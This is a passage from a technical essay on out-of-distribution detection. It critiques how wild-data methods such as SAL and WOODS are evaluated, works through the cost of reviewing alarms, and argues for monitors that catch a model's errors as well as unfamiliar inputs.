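where R* is the lowest classification loss that the network could reach and β limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The filter therefore works best on tasks that the classifier can learn well. The bound on missed outliers becomes small if the wild data differs enough from the in-distribution data. From these results, they show that the finished detector approaches the best achievable error. But the theorem measures that error on the same P_out that supplied the wild outliers, so it gives no guarantee for a new kind.

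With textures as the wild outliers for CIFAR-100, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the ordinary images and missed 30% of the textures. At π = 10%, about 68% of the selected images are real outliers. At π = 1%, only 16% would be if the error rates stayed the same. Neither Du and colleagues nor Katz-Samuels and colleagues report results for π below 5%.

SAL's headline result is an average FPR95 of 1.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.80% for WOODS. The 7.80% matches the score of a WOODS variant that uses a separate small network for detection. Katz-Samuels and colleagues did not expect this variant to do as well as the standard version on new kinds of outlier. The standard version scored 11.53%. In all of these results, the wild outliers come from the test collection.

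When the wild outliers for CIFAR-10 were random images, SAL's average FPR95 over the five other collections was 7.5%, about ten times its 0.71% with matching outliers. WOODS had a worse average FPR95, 9.6%, but a slightly better average AUROC, 97.9% against 97.5%, so it isn't clear which method handles unfamiliar outliers better. Du and colleagues also call a test "unseen" when the wild data contains cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures and the test contains shrunken ones, or the reverse. Although both sets come from one collection, SAL accepted 43.1% of the shrunken pictures and 19.3% of the crops.

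Near-OOD data remains difficult even when the outliers in the wild training data and the test outliers are of the same kind. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 images as both sets of outliers, SAL accepted 24.5% of the test outliers as in-distribution, and WOODS accepted 38.9%.

### When a deployment justifies matching outliers

Training on wild outliers from the test collection is outlier leakage when the claim is about unknown outliers. The same setup is a fair test of a system that trains on last month's inputs and receives similar ones next month, such as the sorting line whose camera records no outliers except empty trays and upside-down boxes. It is usually not a fair test of a filter for malicious prompts, because attackers can change their methods once the filter starts to catch them.

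Developers can check which case they are in by training on inputs up to a certain date and testing on later ones. A random split of the same recordings would hide any change over time.

A deployed system's recorded inputs can miss rare kinds of outliers, especially if there are few recordings. If one kind of outlier makes up a share q of all inputs, and inputs arrive independently, the chance that it is missing from n recorded inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A kind that makes up one input in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of being missing from a record of 100,000 inputs. Recorded inputs therefore help mainly with common outliers, and rare ones may need simulation or a deliberate search.

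### Alarms, reviewers and missed outliers

To learn what the detector catches, a developer needs people to review its alarms. How many alarms are worth their time depends on how common outliers are. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured. They assume a detector that catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 9.5% of normal inputs, which was the average performance of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.

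| Outliers among the inputs | Correct alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in some bacterial samples | 5,700 | 380 | 94% |
| One per five normal inputs | 1,583 | 792 | 67% |
| One input in 100 | 95 | 941 | 9% |
| One input in 1,000 | 10 | 949 | 1% |

If one in 100 inputs were an outlier, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.5% to just under 1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

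Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, one in 100 of them is an outlier, and a reviewer needs a minute for each alarm. The 1,036 daily alarms take about 17 hours to review, or 11 minutes for every real outlier found. Specialists reviewing medical scans would take longer and cost more. If the detector also misses every instance of a new kind of outlier that arrives 20 times a day, and review and retraining take two weeks, 280 will get through before the detector is updated.

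*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses human feedback to learn from OOD data, and *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses it to control a detector's mistakes. Any such scheme has to decide which inputs people see, because people who see only the inputs the detector flags never see the outliers it missed.

This also biases the next round of training. If two kinds of outlier are equally common and the detector catches 90% of one and 10% of the other, nine tenths of the outliers that reviewers confirm are of the kind it already detects well. The detector misses half of all outliers, but reviewers can't tell this from the alarms they review.

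Reviewers can find missed outliers by checking a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. In the example with 10,000 inputs a day, only about one in 1,800 of these inputs is an outlier, so a reviewer would need about 30 hours to find one. Checking only inputs just below the threshold takes less time, but it misses outliers that score far below it. User complaints and downstream faults can also reveal missed outliers, but often only after some damage.

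A random sample also lets a developer estimate the chance that the next outlier will be of a new kind. The standard Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of outliers in the sample. If reviewers sort 500 outliers into kinds and 40 kinds appear once, the chance is about 8%. The estimate is valid only if the sample is random and the mix of outliers stays the same, so reviewed alarms alone aren't enough.

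### Catching errors instead of outliers

An alarm can correctly identify an input as OOD and still be useless, as when the MOOD monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations. Guerin et al. argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the monitor should reject everything outside that scope. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes and so need different monitors.

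To test how well OOD detection catches a network's errors, one study simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels. The study tested this detector with two types of network on 27 sets of outliers: new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Even on new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also misclassifies some ordinary images. It missed more on altered images and attacks.

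Rejecting OOD data can mean rejecting many correct answers. A network that classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly still got 80.4% right after a moderate change in brightness. If the developer counts the brighter images as OOD, a perfect OOD detector discards all of them, including those the network got right.

The 7% depends on how common outliers are, and in many deployments the problem would be worse. Take the network with 93.7% accuracy and equal numbers of ordinary images and images from new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 94% of its errors. If only one image in 100 comes from a new class, the detector catches 14%, because almost all errors now occur on ordinary images. (These figures are again arithmetic.)

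Guerin et al. also compared six monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or outliers. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of outliers. A developer who picks a monitor by its results on an OOD benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

The argument for detecting errors rather than OOD inputs is convincing for a classifier in a safety-critical system, where wrong answers cause the harm. But unseen outliers remain a problem, because a test of error detection needs inputs on which the model fails, and the developer may not have collected the ones that will matter. Both goals also require flagging every outlier from a new class, since any answer the classifier gives is wrong. OOD detection has a separate use too, because it can find unfamiliar inputs for the next training set even when the model happened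 to answer them correctly.

### Deployments narrower than the training data

Outliers may also be less of a concern when a system is built on a web-pretrained language model. Developers mostly adapt such a model to one job by giving it a fixed prompt, fine-tuning it on one dataset or training a smaller model to imitate it. Hardly anyone has input text more varied than the web. An insurer that uses such a model to sort claims will probably send it few documents unlike anything in its pretraining data.

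If that is right, the insurer will never receive many of the outliers that researchers test on, and those it does receive may fall into a few recurring kinds that it can record. Wild-data methods work best in this situation.

But a narrow deployment is still a distribution shift. Even if the web contains similar documents, the insurer's claims are distributed differently from web text, and a model that is accurate on average may be unreliable on them. After fine-tuning, it may also be relevant to compare the claims with the fine-tuning set, which is much smaller, so more of the claims are OOD relative to it.

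Narrow deployments also produce inputs that depend on one another. If the camera lens on a sorting line stays dirty for three days, the camera may record thousands of blurred pictures, but they amount to one example of a dirty lens. Developers should therefore put all pictures from one incident in either the training data or the test data, and test on incidents that happened later than those in the training data.
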